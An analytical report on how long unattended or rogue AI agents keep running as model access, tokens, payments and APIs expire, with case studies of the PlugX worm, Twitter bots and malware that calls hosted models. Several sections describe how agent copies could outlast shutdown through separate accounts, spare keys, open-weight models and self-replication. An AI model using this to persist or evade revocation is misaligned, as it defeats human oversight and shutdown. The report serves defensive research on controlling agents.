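# How long unsupervised AI agents last when credentials expire and platforms change

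## What an unattended agent needs, and how each need runs out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. It may answer email, edit code or place orders. Most agents finish a task in minutes or hours while somebody watches. Others run for months, and some keep running after the people who started them have stopped watching. These agents still depend on keys, accounts, payments, a model and interfaces that other people control, and nearly all of these expire or change.

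An agent's shelf life is how long it keeps working if no person renews or repairs anything for it. Defenders want an agent that has escaped control to run out of keys and money quickly, while companies that run agents for years don't want them to break every few weeks. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long an agent lasts once its operator is gone, so the evidence is indirect: the lifetimes that providers publish, software and malware that outlived its makers, company agents whose owners moved on, and a few experiments.

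### Rogue and orphaned agents

A rogue agent acts against the intent of whoever deployed it and outside their control. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) uses the term "rogue AI" more narrowly, only for systems that have escaped human control and pursue their own goals. An orphaned agent still runs although nobody responsible for it is watching, whether or not it misbehaves.

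*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that was becoming orphaned in the legal department of a large aerospace company. Employees with no training in reliability engineering had built it, and it had begun to handle sensitive work. When somebody asked how the department would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, no one could answer.

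An agent can be both rogue and orphaned. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across several organisations, covers this overlap under rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing resources and evade shutdown. In this scenario, instances that an organisation believes it has decommissioned keep running as a "shadow population", and their actions still count as the organisation's own.

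Orphaned and rogue agents differ in how they respond when something expires. An orphaned agent can usually perform only the renewals that its makers programmed. It may fetch a new access token every hour for years, but if its model disappears, it produces errors until a person edits its settings. A rogue agent may try to switch to another account, key or model. A rule that removes orphaned agents may therefore do little against rogue ones. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because an orphaned agent with a capable model and wide permissions could treat an expired key as a fault to fix as part of its job.

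### The list of needs

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) breaks autonomous replication down into earning money, acquiring computing power, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to change. Levy and Berger take the company's perspective and list nine ways a long-lived agent fails, including a changed model, a broken tool, an expired permission and the lack of a valid owner. They drew the list from the literature on software operations and from what they saw at the aerospace company, and tested their checking tool on six scenarios they wrote themselves. The list is a good guide to what can break, but it doesn't cover how often these failures happen.

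Together, the two accounts suggest six needs: model access, computing, money, accounts, tool APIs and network names. An API is an interface that lets one program call another. The lifetimes below come mainly from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations*, OpenAI's retirement schedule and Microsoft's token rules. Computing, money and network names follow no common schedule and last roughly as long as somebody pays.

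| Need | Usual lifetime | What ends it | Does renewal need a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | About 12 to 29 months for most stable text models; often 3 to 10 months for previews | Retirement, usually after notice | Yes, unless the provider redirects requests or the agent can switch models |
| Accounts and their credentials | Minutes to 90 days for many tokens; static keys often have no end date | Expiry, revocation, removal of the owner, a failed identity check | Varies by provider |
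| Tool APIs | Months for previews; often no fixed term otherwise | Retirement or a change of format | Usually, because somebody must rewrite the calls |
| Computing | As long as payment continues | Unpaid bills, a closed account, retirement of a hosted version | Not while payment continues |
| Money | Until the balance or the card runs out | An empty balance, an expired card, a spending cap | Yes for a card; no for a wallet with income |
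| Network names | The registration term | Non-payment | Not while automatic payment works |

### Model access and tool interfaces

Most agents depend on a model hosted by a company that will eventually retire it. Companies announce the end of a model or API (deprecation) before they shut it down (retirement). Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though a preview model may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts models from other developers, gives 14 days.

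Anthropic says in its help pages that its models are usually deprecated when they are about a year old. Recent dates fit this, counting from the date in each model's name. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly 12 months, to 5 August 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted 13, though Claude Haiku 3 lasted 25. OpenAI's models tend to last somewhat longer. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in January 2027, after 29.

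The warnings go to customers by email, so they don't help an agent whose customer has stopped reading them. For example, Make, a service that lets people chain applications together, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any chain calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. To fix a chain, the user had to open it and pick another model.

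Google often handles retirement differently, by redirecting requests for the old model to its successor. Since 8 October 2026, it has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It did the same for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, when it shut that model down less than four months after release and eleven days after giving notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's page, lists the same plan for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from 1 December 2026. An orphaned agent that uses one of these names keeps running after its model is retired, but on a model that nobody has tested for the job. This is a case of what Levy and Berger call silent degradation, in which an agent keeps producing output while its reliability falls.

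A program can also do part of the migration itself. OpenAI publishes the shutdown dates it has set in a machine-readable field, so an agent could look up its own model's date and choose a replacement in time. Changing the model name may not be enough, however. Claude 4.7 and later models reject requests that set "temperature", a number that controls how random the output is, to anything but its default, so an agent that kept its old settings could fail on its first call. An agent can avoid retirement dates altogether by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, but it must then find and pay for machines that can run the model.

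Tool interfaces can change faster than models, at least while they are previews. On 6 May 2026, Google announced a new request format for its Interactions API and said it would remove the old one on 8 June, 33 days later. Google also released a version of its Antigravity agent, which runs on Google's own machines, on 19 May 2026, replaced it on 17 September and scheduled the old version's shutdown for 5 October. The new version renamed most of the built-in tools and changed their parameters, so developers whose programs read those tool calls had 18 days to update their code. OpenAI gave nearly six months' notice that it would close Agent Builder, its product for assembling agents. An agent built only on mature interfaces would break less often than these dates suggest.

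### Money, computing and identity

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines whether an agent could earn enough to pay for its own model calls, tools, computing, storage and transaction fees, with a reserve for months when it earns less. An agent would struggle to use a bank account because it has no legal identity. A cryptocurrency wallet avoids this problem because whoever holds its secret key controls the money. The agent would then need sellers of model access and cloud computing who accept cryptocurrency.

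A wallet key has no expiry date, so the agent doesn't have to renew it, but it has the harder job of keeping the balance above zero. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* argues that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, partly because it is a step towards buying computing power. OpenLife and Spore.fun, two projects that set agents to keep themselves running, give some early evidence on whether agents can keep the balance above zero in practice.

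An agent that pays by card can do so only until the card expires. The provider may also require the account holder to prove that they are a real, identifiable person or company. These identity checks follow no schedule that an agent could plan around, and a program cannot pass one honestly without a person behind it. Billing rules can change too. In March 2026, Google introduced spending caps and prepaid plans for its model API and warned that existing accounts might be affected.

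An orphaned agent may be the least likely of all unattended agents to run out of money. If its costs go to a company account and nobody questions the bill, its money lasts as long as the company's does. An agent's network name, the address other machines use to reach it, lapses when nobody pays to renew it, but an agent that only makes outgoing calls may not need one.

### Expiry, rotation and revocation

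A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, API key, token or certificate. It expires on a set date unless the issuer revokes it, which means cancelling it early. The owner can also rotate it, which means replacing it with a new one, but the old credential and any agent that holds it keep working until the old credential expires or somebody revokes it.

A refresh token is a long-lived credential that a program exchanges for short-lived access tokens, which give it access to the service. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 24 hours for one class of browser application and 90 days for everything else. Each exchange also returns a new refresh token, and Microsoft does not revoke the old one. A program that makes the exchange at least once every 90 days and stores the new token can therefore keep its access with no person involved. When Microsoft introduced these defaults,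 *Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD* (Simons, 2017) described the 90 days as a limit on inactivity and gave the maximum age as "until-revoked".

Someone who copied an old token can also keep exchanging it after the owner has moved to a new one. If the program runs on a server and can keep its own secret, its tokens survive both a password change by the user and a reset by an administrator. They end when either person revokes the tokens themselves.

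At Okta, another identity provider, a replacement token instead keeps the expiry date of the token it replaces. On one of Okta's two server types, the user must sign in again after 90 days, so an unattended agent lasts three months at most. Microsoft's documentation also mentions 90 days, but under its rule an agent can last for years. Google's limit depends on a project setting that many users never think about. In *Refresh token expiring in 7 days*, a forum thread from 2024, a Google support adviser explained that refresh tokens last a week while a project's status is "Testing", and that switching the status to "In production" avoids the limit.

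Static API keys are simpler and often last longer. The creator of an Anthropic API key can set it to expire after 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days or a custom period, or never, and an expired key can't be reactivated (Anthropic, *Authentication*). Sanity's *Set API token expiration in Manage* (2026) announced optional expiration dates for tokens on its content platform and kept "no expiration" as the default. The code-hosting service GitHub began to allow tokens without an expiration date for personal projects (GitHub, 2024). GitHub revokes tokens that have gone unused for a year or been pushed to a public repository, but the one-year rule doesn't affect an agent that uses its token every day.

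Organisations can cap these lifetimes, but not every cap affects agents that are already running. GitHub checks its limit when a program uses a token, so a call with an existing token fails if the token's lifetime is too long. Mistral's *API key expiration policy*, which is off by default, applies only when somebody creates a key. Switching it on leaves existing keys unchanged, including those with no end date, so it would not stop orphaned agents that are already running.

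How long a key lasts also depends on who owns it. On Anthropic's platform, a personal key stops working when its owner leaves the organisation. A service account key belongs to a non-human account and lasts until somebody archives that account. An older type, the workspace key, keeps working even if its creator leaves. Anthropic recommends service accounts for unattended work, which makes sense because a production system shouldn't fail when an engineer resigns. However, an agent using a service account can keep running after everyone who knew its purpose has left.

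Very short token lifetimes do not necessarily stop an orphaned agent either. In Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a program exchanges an identity verified by its cloud platform for tokens that expire in minutes, and Anthropic's software library fetches each new token automatically. A stolen token soon stops working, but an orphaned agent on the original machine keeps running because the machine's identity has not expired. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, makes the general point that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse.

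### An illustrative estimate of expected life

A simple formula shows which of these endings matter most. Suppose that dependency i breaks λᵢ times a year, at random, and that the agent repairs each break with probability pᵢ. Breaks that it cannot repair then arrive at a rate of λᵢ(1 − pᵢ) a year. If the dependencies fail independently and any unrepaired break is fatal, the rates add up, and the expected life in years is

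1 / Σ λᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The numbers below are for illustration only. Twelve token breaks a year correspond to keys that last a month, and one model break a year is close to Anthropic's record. The other two frequencies and all four repair probabilities are guesses.

| Dependency | Breaks a year (λ) | Chance of repair (p) | Fatal breaks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Model retirement | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
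| Identity check | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Payment card | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The fatal breaks add up to about 0.82 a year, which gives an agent an expected life of about 1.2 years. At that rate, half of all such agents would stop within ten months, and about one in twelve would still be running after three years.

Without the identity check, the agent's expected life doubles to about 2.4 years. If the check remained and the provider halved the life of its tokens, every customer would have twelve more renewals a year, but this agent's expected life would fall by less than two months, to about 1.1 years. The identity check happens only once every two years but shortens the agent's life far more, because the agent seldom gets past it. This conclusion depends on the guess that the agent repairs 99% of token breaks. If it repaired only 90%, tokens would become the largest threat on the list.

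At the same frequencies, an orphaned agent that can repair nothing has an expected life of 26 days. If its software renews tokens automatically but it can repair nothing else, it has an expected life of between six and seven months. Whether a developer switched on automatic renewal explains most of the difference between short-lived and long-lived orphans.

The formula is flawed because it treats expiry dates as random when they are fixed. A log that a user posted in *Sage CRM OAuth 2.0 with Outlook/Azure refresh token error* shows a mailbox connection that failed on 30 July 2024, when a token issued on 1 May reached its limit of 90 days without use. The formula would give an orphaned agent with a 30-day key a small chance of lasting 60 days, but the agent will stop by day 30. An agent may have a year before its first model retirement if it started on a newly released model, but two months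 if it started on an old one.

The dependencies also do not fail independently. A declined card can cut off both the model and the computing, and opening a replacement account may require the same card. Copies of an agent that share a credential also fail together. But losing a dependency does not always stop an agent. An agent with accounts at two model providers survives the loss of one, and many failures leave an agent working badly instead of stopping it.

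### Why a limit on one agent need not limit a population

An agent that can copy itself can persist even if each copy is short-lived. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes this as moving persistence from the single instance to the lineage. Suppose each running copy makes new copies at rate b and dies at rate h, where h is one divided by the expected life, or 0.82 a year in the example above. If copies live and die independently, the lineage is certain to die out only if b ≤ h.

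The reasoning is short. Let q be the chance that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is either its death, with probability h/(b + h), or the making of a second copy, with probability b/(b + h). In the second case both resulting lines must die out, which has probability q². So

q = h/(b + h) + b/(b + h) · q²,

and the solutions are q = 1 and q = h/b. When b is no larger than h, extinction is certain. When b is larger, the chance of extinction is h/b. At two new copies a year, a line that starts from one agent dies out with a probability of about 41%, and a line that starts from three with a probability of about 7%.

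Shortening agents' lives still makes it harder for a line of copies to last. With the identity check, a line needs more than 0.82 new copies per agent per year to have any chance of lasting, compared with 0.42 without it. Identity checks raise h, the rate at which agents stop. They also lower b, the rate of copying, when a copy needs its own account and payment method, because it must pass the same checks before it can start. A time-to-live is a preset limit after which a permission or an agent ends unless somebody renews it. It also raises h, provided that copies cannot renew it for one another.

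Assuming constant rates may overstate the defender's chances over longer periods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that copies that evade detection or earn money more efficiently will displace the others, and in that case h falls as the population grows.

Shared credentials make agents easier to shut down. If a thousand copies call a model with one API key, revoking that key stops them all, unless one of them has another key in reserve. If failures that affect every copy keep recurring and no copy survives them, the line eventually ends, however fast it copies itself. To avoid this, the copies need to obtain separate accounts, separate money and preferably different models.

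## Software that outlived its operators: the PlugX worm and Twitter's automated accounts

Some programs much simpler than AI agents have kept running after their makers stopped maintaining them, while others have stopped within days of a rule change. The PlugX worm was still active on tens of thousands of computers after its operators abandoned its control server. On Twitter (now X), many automated accounts stopped posting in 2023 because the company changed its API terms.

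### A worm with nobody in control

PlugX is a program that lets an outsider control an infected computer and copy files from it. Hacking groups linked to the Chinese state have used it since at least 2008. In 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda enabled it to spread through USB flash drives, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. This made it a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and let it reach computers with no internet connection.

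On an infected flash drive, the user sees a shortcut, and the real files are in a hidden folder. Opening the shortcut starts the worm, which shows the user the files, copies itself to the computer and sets itself to start again later. It then infects any other flash drive plugged into that computer and contacts a control server for commands. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* traces one variant from Papua New Guinea in August 2022 to Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria in the following months.

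In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) report that they checked this variant's server for the French security company Sekoia on 21 September 2023, found that it no longer answered, and took over its IP address for $7. Their replacement server received about 1,000 requests a second, although they had expected only a few thousand infected machines. Over the next six months, between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted it each day, and more than 2.5 million did so at least once.

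These figures count internet addresses, which are a poor guide to the number of machines. A home connection may change its address many times in six months, so 2.5 million is probably far too high. The daily figure could be too low, because all the computers in an office may share one address. The counts also don't show how long a single infection lasts. The daily total would stay level if almost no infections disappeared, but also if each was short-lived and flash drives created new ones at the same rate as old ones disappeared.

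It is also unclear when the operators gave up the server, so the worm may have been contacting a dead address for days or months. It was still doing so when Sekoia took over the address.

### Why losing the server did not stop it

The PlugX worm's operators no longer held the address it had been built to contact, so they could no longer send it commands. The worm kept running and copying itself to flash drives because neither activity needed a response from a server at that address.

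Of the six needs listed earlier, only computing mattered for PlugX's survival, and the owners of the infected machines supplied it without knowing. The worm had no account for a provider to close and no token to renew. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* describes owners as typically unaware of the infection, even after years of published reports about PlugX. Senki's *PlugX Infections* points out that if a machine is still infected, its antivirus software has failed to remove the worm. It is plausible that PlugX survived on computers that nobody updated, but nobody seems to have measured how up to date the infected machines were.

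The worm also had no certificate or public key for verifying that commands came from its original operators. It encrypted its messages, but one part of the key was written into the program, where Aimé and Meslay could read it, and the server supplied the other. Whoever held the server's address could therefore control the abandoned worm, and the address cost $7 to acquire. SecurityWeek reported Sekoia's warning that anyone who took over the server, or could intercept its traffic, could put the infected machines to new malicious uses.

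### Removing it machine by machine

Sekoia could use the same weakness to delete the worm. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and a single reply from the server was enough to trigger it. This cleaned the computer but not any infected flash drive. Aimé and Meslay also wrote a small program that could clean a drive if it was plugged in at the time. That method was more intrusive because it moved the user's files and deleted data the worm had collected.

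Deleting software from strangers' computers raises legal problems, so Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. Each country could supply a list of networks to clean, and Sekoia's server would send the removal command to any infected machine that contacted it from those networks. France began its campaign on 18 July 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for records of infections on their networks, 22 were interested in removal and ten carried it out, mostly with the simpler method.

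The Hacker News (2024) reported in an update that Sekoia had sent 59,475 removal payloads to 5,539 addresses by December 2024. That is an average of nearly eleven payloads per address, perhaps because several machines shared an address or some machines needed more than one attempt. The payload count is not a count of machines confirmed clean. Sekoia said the number of addresses was small because the participating countries were not the most infected and some had listed only a few networks.

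In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. The US and Sekoia totals may overlap, but even added together they come to fewer than 10,000, or about a tenth of the addresses that had contacted Sekoia's server on a typical day. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way the worm spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable". The cleanups couldn't reach machines without an internet connection, and a stored infected drive could start the worm again years later.

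### What Twitter changed

Twitter's automated accounts, or bots, posted weather warnings, train delays, pictures of animals and a lot of spam. Each bot was a program on somebody's computer that posted through Twitter's API, usually for free. On 1 February 2023 Twitter announced that free access would end on 9 February, giving operators eight days to prepare (SiliconANGLE, *Twitter is closing free access to its API starting Feb. 9*, 2023).

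The plan then changed several times. Three days later, Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, promised that bots "providing good content" would keep free access, according to Michigan Public (2023). On 8 February the company announced a new kind of free access, then postponed the whole change without giving a date. In mid-March the Office of Representative Trahan (2023) complained in a letter to Musk that developers and researchers had heard nothing for a month.

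Twitter announced the final terms at the end of March, and *New Twitter API Tiers* (2023) reproduces them. A free plan let a program post up to 1,500 times a month but not read anything. The Basic plan cost $100 a month and allowed some reading and more posting. Twitter would close the old plans within about a month.

An account that posts once an hour makes up to 744 posts a month, about half the free limit. Many simple bots could therefore have continued without paying, but only if somebody signed up for the new plan and, in many cases, rewrote the program to use the newer version of the API. For these bots, the price was less of an obstacle than needing someone to do an afternoon's work. Bots that replied to other users had a harder problem because the free plan did not let them read those users' posts.

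### Which accounts stopped, and which moved

The accounts stopped in waves. Liberate Science, which ran three bots that announced new research papers, closed them in February, before Twitter had enforced anything. Its *Shutting down our preprint bots* (2023) cites the end of free access and the general departure of users from Twitter. In April, Twitter cut off accounts belonging to the US National Weather Service and to public transport agencies in New York and San Francisco, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Twitter Tweaks Nuked These 13 Useful Emergency Service Bots*. Creative Collaboration's *Twitter is suspending API access for popular bots* (2023) reports that popular accounts that posted animal pictures every hour lasted until June. Some of these should have fitted within the free limit. Their operators may never have changed plans, or may have run many accounts through one registered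 app, whose limit applied to all of them combined.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable total. Mendoza (2023), in *RIP Twitter bots*, wrote of "thousands of bot accounts", but this was a prediction made the day after the announcement. The new prices also made a count much harder, because researchers had used the same API to find bots. Without it, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), they cannot identify bots on the platform or check whether their detection methods still work.

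Staying on Twitter was expensive for some public bodies. Pixel Envy's *Public Safety Notification Accounts Are Being Limited by Twitter’s New API Policies* reported that the National Weather Service ran hundreds of largely automated accounts, and that basic access cost $1,200 a year. Separate subscriptions would cost $120,000 a year for every hundred accounts. The actual total might have been lower, because the Basic plan's limits of 3,000 posts a month per user and 50,000 per app suggest that several accounts could have shared a subscription.

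There is little evidence of operators paying to return, and more of bots moving to Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. Volunteers there had already built replacements for Liberate Science's bots. One server, botsin.space, existed to host bots. The *botsin.space postmortem* (2024), by its operator, Muffinlabs, reports that monthly active accounts rose from 700 to 1,100 in 2022, the year Musk bought Twitter, before the API change. By late 2024 the server had a few thousand active bots, according to *Last Week in Fediverse*.

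After the move, these bots depended on one volunteer's willingness to keep the server going. He had run it for long stretches with little attention, but the rise in traffic increased his costs and workload, and on 16 December 2024 he closed it to new posts. He turned down several offers to take it over, partly to protect the privacy of the people behind the bots. A bot that had moved there when Twitter first announced its change had to move again after less than two years. Some were not moved again. Kingsborough LibTech's *Thanksgiving challenge, bots edition* describes one person's plan to find new homes for three of their five bots on the server.

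Bots that stayed on Twitter faced further changes. The company later cut the free plan's limit from 1,500 posts a month to 500, as TechRadar's *X is ramping up the cost of its basic API tier* reported, so an hourly bot would run out of posts about three weeks into each month. In February 2026 the company moved active users of the free plan to pay-per-use pricing and gave them a single $10 voucher. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) notes that only apps serving the public good kept free access. An hourly bot that began in 2022 would have needed a new plan in 2023, a slower schedule after the cut, and somebody to pay for its posts from 2026.

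### Permission from a third party

The two cases differ mainly in whether the program needed ongoing permission from somebody else. Every post by a Twitter bot was a request that Twitter could refuse. PlugX regularly checked a server for commands, but it kept running when none came.

Two cases can't establish this on their own, particularly as PlugX had other advantages. It copied itself and hid from the owners of the computers it infected, while a typical bot did neither. But the same pattern appears within each case. When the PlugX server went down, the worm could no longer take commands, the one function that depended on the server, but it kept the functions that needed only the infected computer. When Twitter refused a bot's requests, the bot could no longer post, but the program could keep running on its owner's machine.

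This also made the bots much easier to stop. Twitter could cut off every account on an old plan without knowing where any of the programs ran, whereas the effort to remove PlugX required warrants, lists of networks and the cooperation of many governments, and still missed most of the infections.

But Twitter's method was poor at separating harmful bots from harmless ones. *Twitter’s API Crackdown Will Hit More Than Just Bots* (Stokel-Walker, 2023) reported Musk's claim that charging at least $100 a month would "clean things up greatly". *New Twitter API Tiers* argued that the plan made little sense as a way to stop bots, since posting remained free. A spammer could sign up for a new key as easily as a weather service could, and probably had more reason to. The change was hardest on bots whose operators had lost interest or had no budget, whether or not the bots were harmful.

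### Differences from AI agents

Neither PlugX nor a typical Twitter bot could repair itself. A capable AI agent in the bot's position might have read the announcement, registered for the free plan and rewritten its own code. It would have had more trouble with the $100 plan, which required a way to pay. The Twitter case is therefore better evidence about orphaned agents than about rogue ones.

But PlugX can also lead us to overestimate how long an AI agent would last, because a worm needs very little computing. It can run unnoticed on an old office computer, while a large language model needs expensive hardware and would slow an ordinary machine badly, if it ran at all. A small open-weight model could run on more machines but would be less able to deal with problems. An agent could instead stay small and send its requests to a hosted model, as some recent malware does, but it would then need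 the provider's permission for every step.

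## Malware that relied on a hosted model or interface

Some recent malware calls a language model or another service that an AI company runs. The company can cut off every infected machine that shares an API key by cancelling that key, which takes far less work than removing PlugX from machines one by one. But the company first has to learn that malware is using the key, and it can't cut off malware that uses a model running on somebody else's hardware.

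Malware programs that rely on a hosted model or interface are rare, and many are experimental. Most are much simpler than agents. They request a few commands or a piece of code from a model and run the result. They still give some evidence of how long access lasts when the account holder is hostile.

### Searching for keys inside programs

A program that calls a hosted model often carries an API key, and anyone who obtains the file can look for it. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe how SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for these keys in a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. Each provider's keys follow a recognisable pattern, so the researchers wrote rules to match the patterns. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 distinct keys.

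Paganini (2025) reports in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* that most of these were harmless leaks. The researchers therefore also looked for prompts, the written instructions a program sends to a model, and used a language model to judge which ones looked malicious.

The count doesn't show how many of the leaked keys still worked. For *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein ran a separate search of VirusTotal in 2026, found 647 distinct keys, and tested each with a harmless request to its provider. About 99.5% no longer worked. The three that still worked were Google keys in recently uploaded Android apps.

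Fishbein infers that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel any they find. That is plausible, but many of the files were old, and some keys may have expired or been replaced by their owners. A single test also can't show whether a typical key stopped working within days of the upload or years later. If providers do scan VirusTotal, the scan can't find a key inside malware until somebody uploads a copy.

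### MalTerminal and a deprecated endpoint

The SentinelLABS search turned up MalTerminal, a Windows program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers concluded that somebody had probably written it before early November 2023, because it called an API endpoint (an address that receives requests) that OpenAI deprecated at that time. That would make it the earliest known malware with a language model built in. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testing.

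MalTerminal may have kept working after November 2023, because a deprecated endpoint can stay in service for months or years. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* describes the endpoint MalTerminal used as "killed off" in late 2023, while Fishbein calls it "now-retired" without giving a date.

The distinction also makes the dating slightly less certain, because someone who copies old example code can write a new program that uses a deprecated endpoint while it still works. Nobody knows whether any copy of MalTerminal was in use when the endpoint closed, so it is poor evidence of what retirement does to a hostile program.

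### LameHug and its 270 tokens

Attackers emailed LameHug to government bodies inside an archive that looked like a ministry document. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found it on 10 July 2025 and, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, describes it as the first malware GTIG had seen calling a language model in a live operation.

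LameHug sent fixed prompts to a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The model returned Windows commands for collecting system information and copying documents, and LameHug ran them without checking them. Hugging Face could stop this by refusing LameHug's access tokens, but Alibaba could not have stopped it by withdrawing Qwen, because other people already had copies of the model. Since the prompts never changed, LameHug's developers could probably have avoided depending on a hosted model by writing suitable commands into the program.

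It is unclear how many tokens LameHug carried. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Cato Networks, a security company, counted about 270 Hugging Face tokens that the attackers had used. But Fishbein lists no embedded key for LameHug and leaves open whether it carried a token or registered for one as it ran. Cato and Fishbein may have relied on different samples. Cato's count also doesn't show that any single copy held all 270 tokens as spares. It is also unclear where the tokens came from. Google thought they were probably stolen, while Fishbein points out that Hugging Face gives tokens to free accounts with no payment method.

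If one copy did hold 270 tokens, they would protect it much better against tokens being revoked separately than against all of them being revoked together. If each token had a 99.5% chance of being dead, the rate in Fishbein's sample, and the tokens failed independently, the chance that all of them were dead would be 0.995²⁷⁰, or about 26%, so the program would still work about three times in four. But a defender who obtained the file could extract all 270 tokens and report them together. Spares help most when the tokens belong to many different victims who each have to notice the theft.

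LameHug's operators were still updating it. Google saw new versions that changed how the program hid itself and communicated, so the operators could also have supplied new tokens.

### SesameOp and the two ways it could end

The SesameOp malware let attackers send commands through OpenAI's Assistants API without using a model. Developers used the API to build assistants on OpenAI's models. Microsoft's incident response team discovered SesameOp in July 2025 while investigating a break-in by attackers who had been inside the network for several months.

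SesameOp used this API to receive commands and return results. It listed the assistants in the attackers' account using a key in its settings, and a label on each one showed whether to wait or to collect a command. After running a command, it posted the result to the same account and created a new assistant labeled "Result". Both the commands and the results were encrypted.

Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an API key and an account that it believed the attackers had used. Any copy of SesameOp with that key could no longer collect commands or return results, because its settings had room for only one key. As with PlugX, a disconnected copy could remain on the machine, but OpenAI controlled the account, so no stranger could take it over as Sekoia took over the PlugX address. Disabling the key did not remove the attackers' other malicious software from the network.

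SesameOp would eventually have lost its command channel anyway, because OpenAI planned to close the Assistants API in August 2026. Microsoft gives no date for the revocation, but it came after the discovery in July 2025 and before Microsoft published its account in early November. That was about nine to thirteen months before the scheduled closure.

Revocation came before the API's scheduled closure only because somebody investigated the break-in. OpenAI would have had trouble spotting the account on its own, since the attackers had made a limited number of API calls and never used a model, which left no prompts for a filter to check. If Microsoft had not found SesameOp, the closure would have cut off its commands without anyone needing to know that it existed. But the attackers would have had another year, and they could have used the notice period to move to a different service. Scheduled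 retirement therefore works best as a backstop against programs that nobody has noticed or maintains. Revocation can be much faster, but the time it takes includes the time before anyone discovers the program.

PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that Google found in June 2025, was designed to outlast the retirement of a model version but not the revocation of its API key. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it requested "gemini-1.5-flash-latest", a name that leads to the newest stable version of the model, so that it would keep working when an older version ended. The name still included "1.5", so it probably gave no protection against the end of that whole generation. One variant had the model rewrite the program's code every hour to avoid detection, but the prompt required each new version to keep the same API key, so the rewriting could not help once that key stopped working.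 Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX.

### PromptLock and the open-weight alternative

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Two days later it learned that the program was a research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack. PromptLock is therefore evidence of what such a program would depend on, but not of how long one lasts in use.

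The Hacker News (2025) reported that PromptLock used gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model OpenAI had released earlier that month. It reached the model through Ollama, a program that runs models on a user's own hardware and serves them through an API. The requests did not go to OpenAI, so OpenAI had no key to revoke and could not cut PromptLock off by retiring the model.

Running the model locally also removes the provider's bill. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* puts the cost of one complete attack at about $0.70 through a commercial API. The saving is small, but malware that runs its own model also doesn't need a payment card or an account in somebody's name.

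The program instead needs suitable hardware, because the model takes up several gigabytes and has only the computing power of the victim's machine. According to ESET, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, the attacker can get around this by running the model on a remote server and connecting the infected network to it. But somebody must keep that server running and pay for it, and a hosting company could shut it down. The attacker avoids the model provider's control but depends on a server again, much as PlugX's operators did.

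### What malware authors changed in 2026

Cases from 2026 suggest that some malware authors now expect providers to cancel their keys. Most of them have found ways to replace keys or get more of them, and few seem to have stopped using hosted models.

PROMPTSPY, a program that attacks Android phones, starts with a built-in key for Google's Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new key from their control server while it is running. Google took this as evidence that the developers had planned for defenders to block them, and it disabled the assets it had linked to the operators. If the operators left, nobody would supply new keys, and a running copy of PROMPTSPY would lose access to Gemini the next time its key was revoked.

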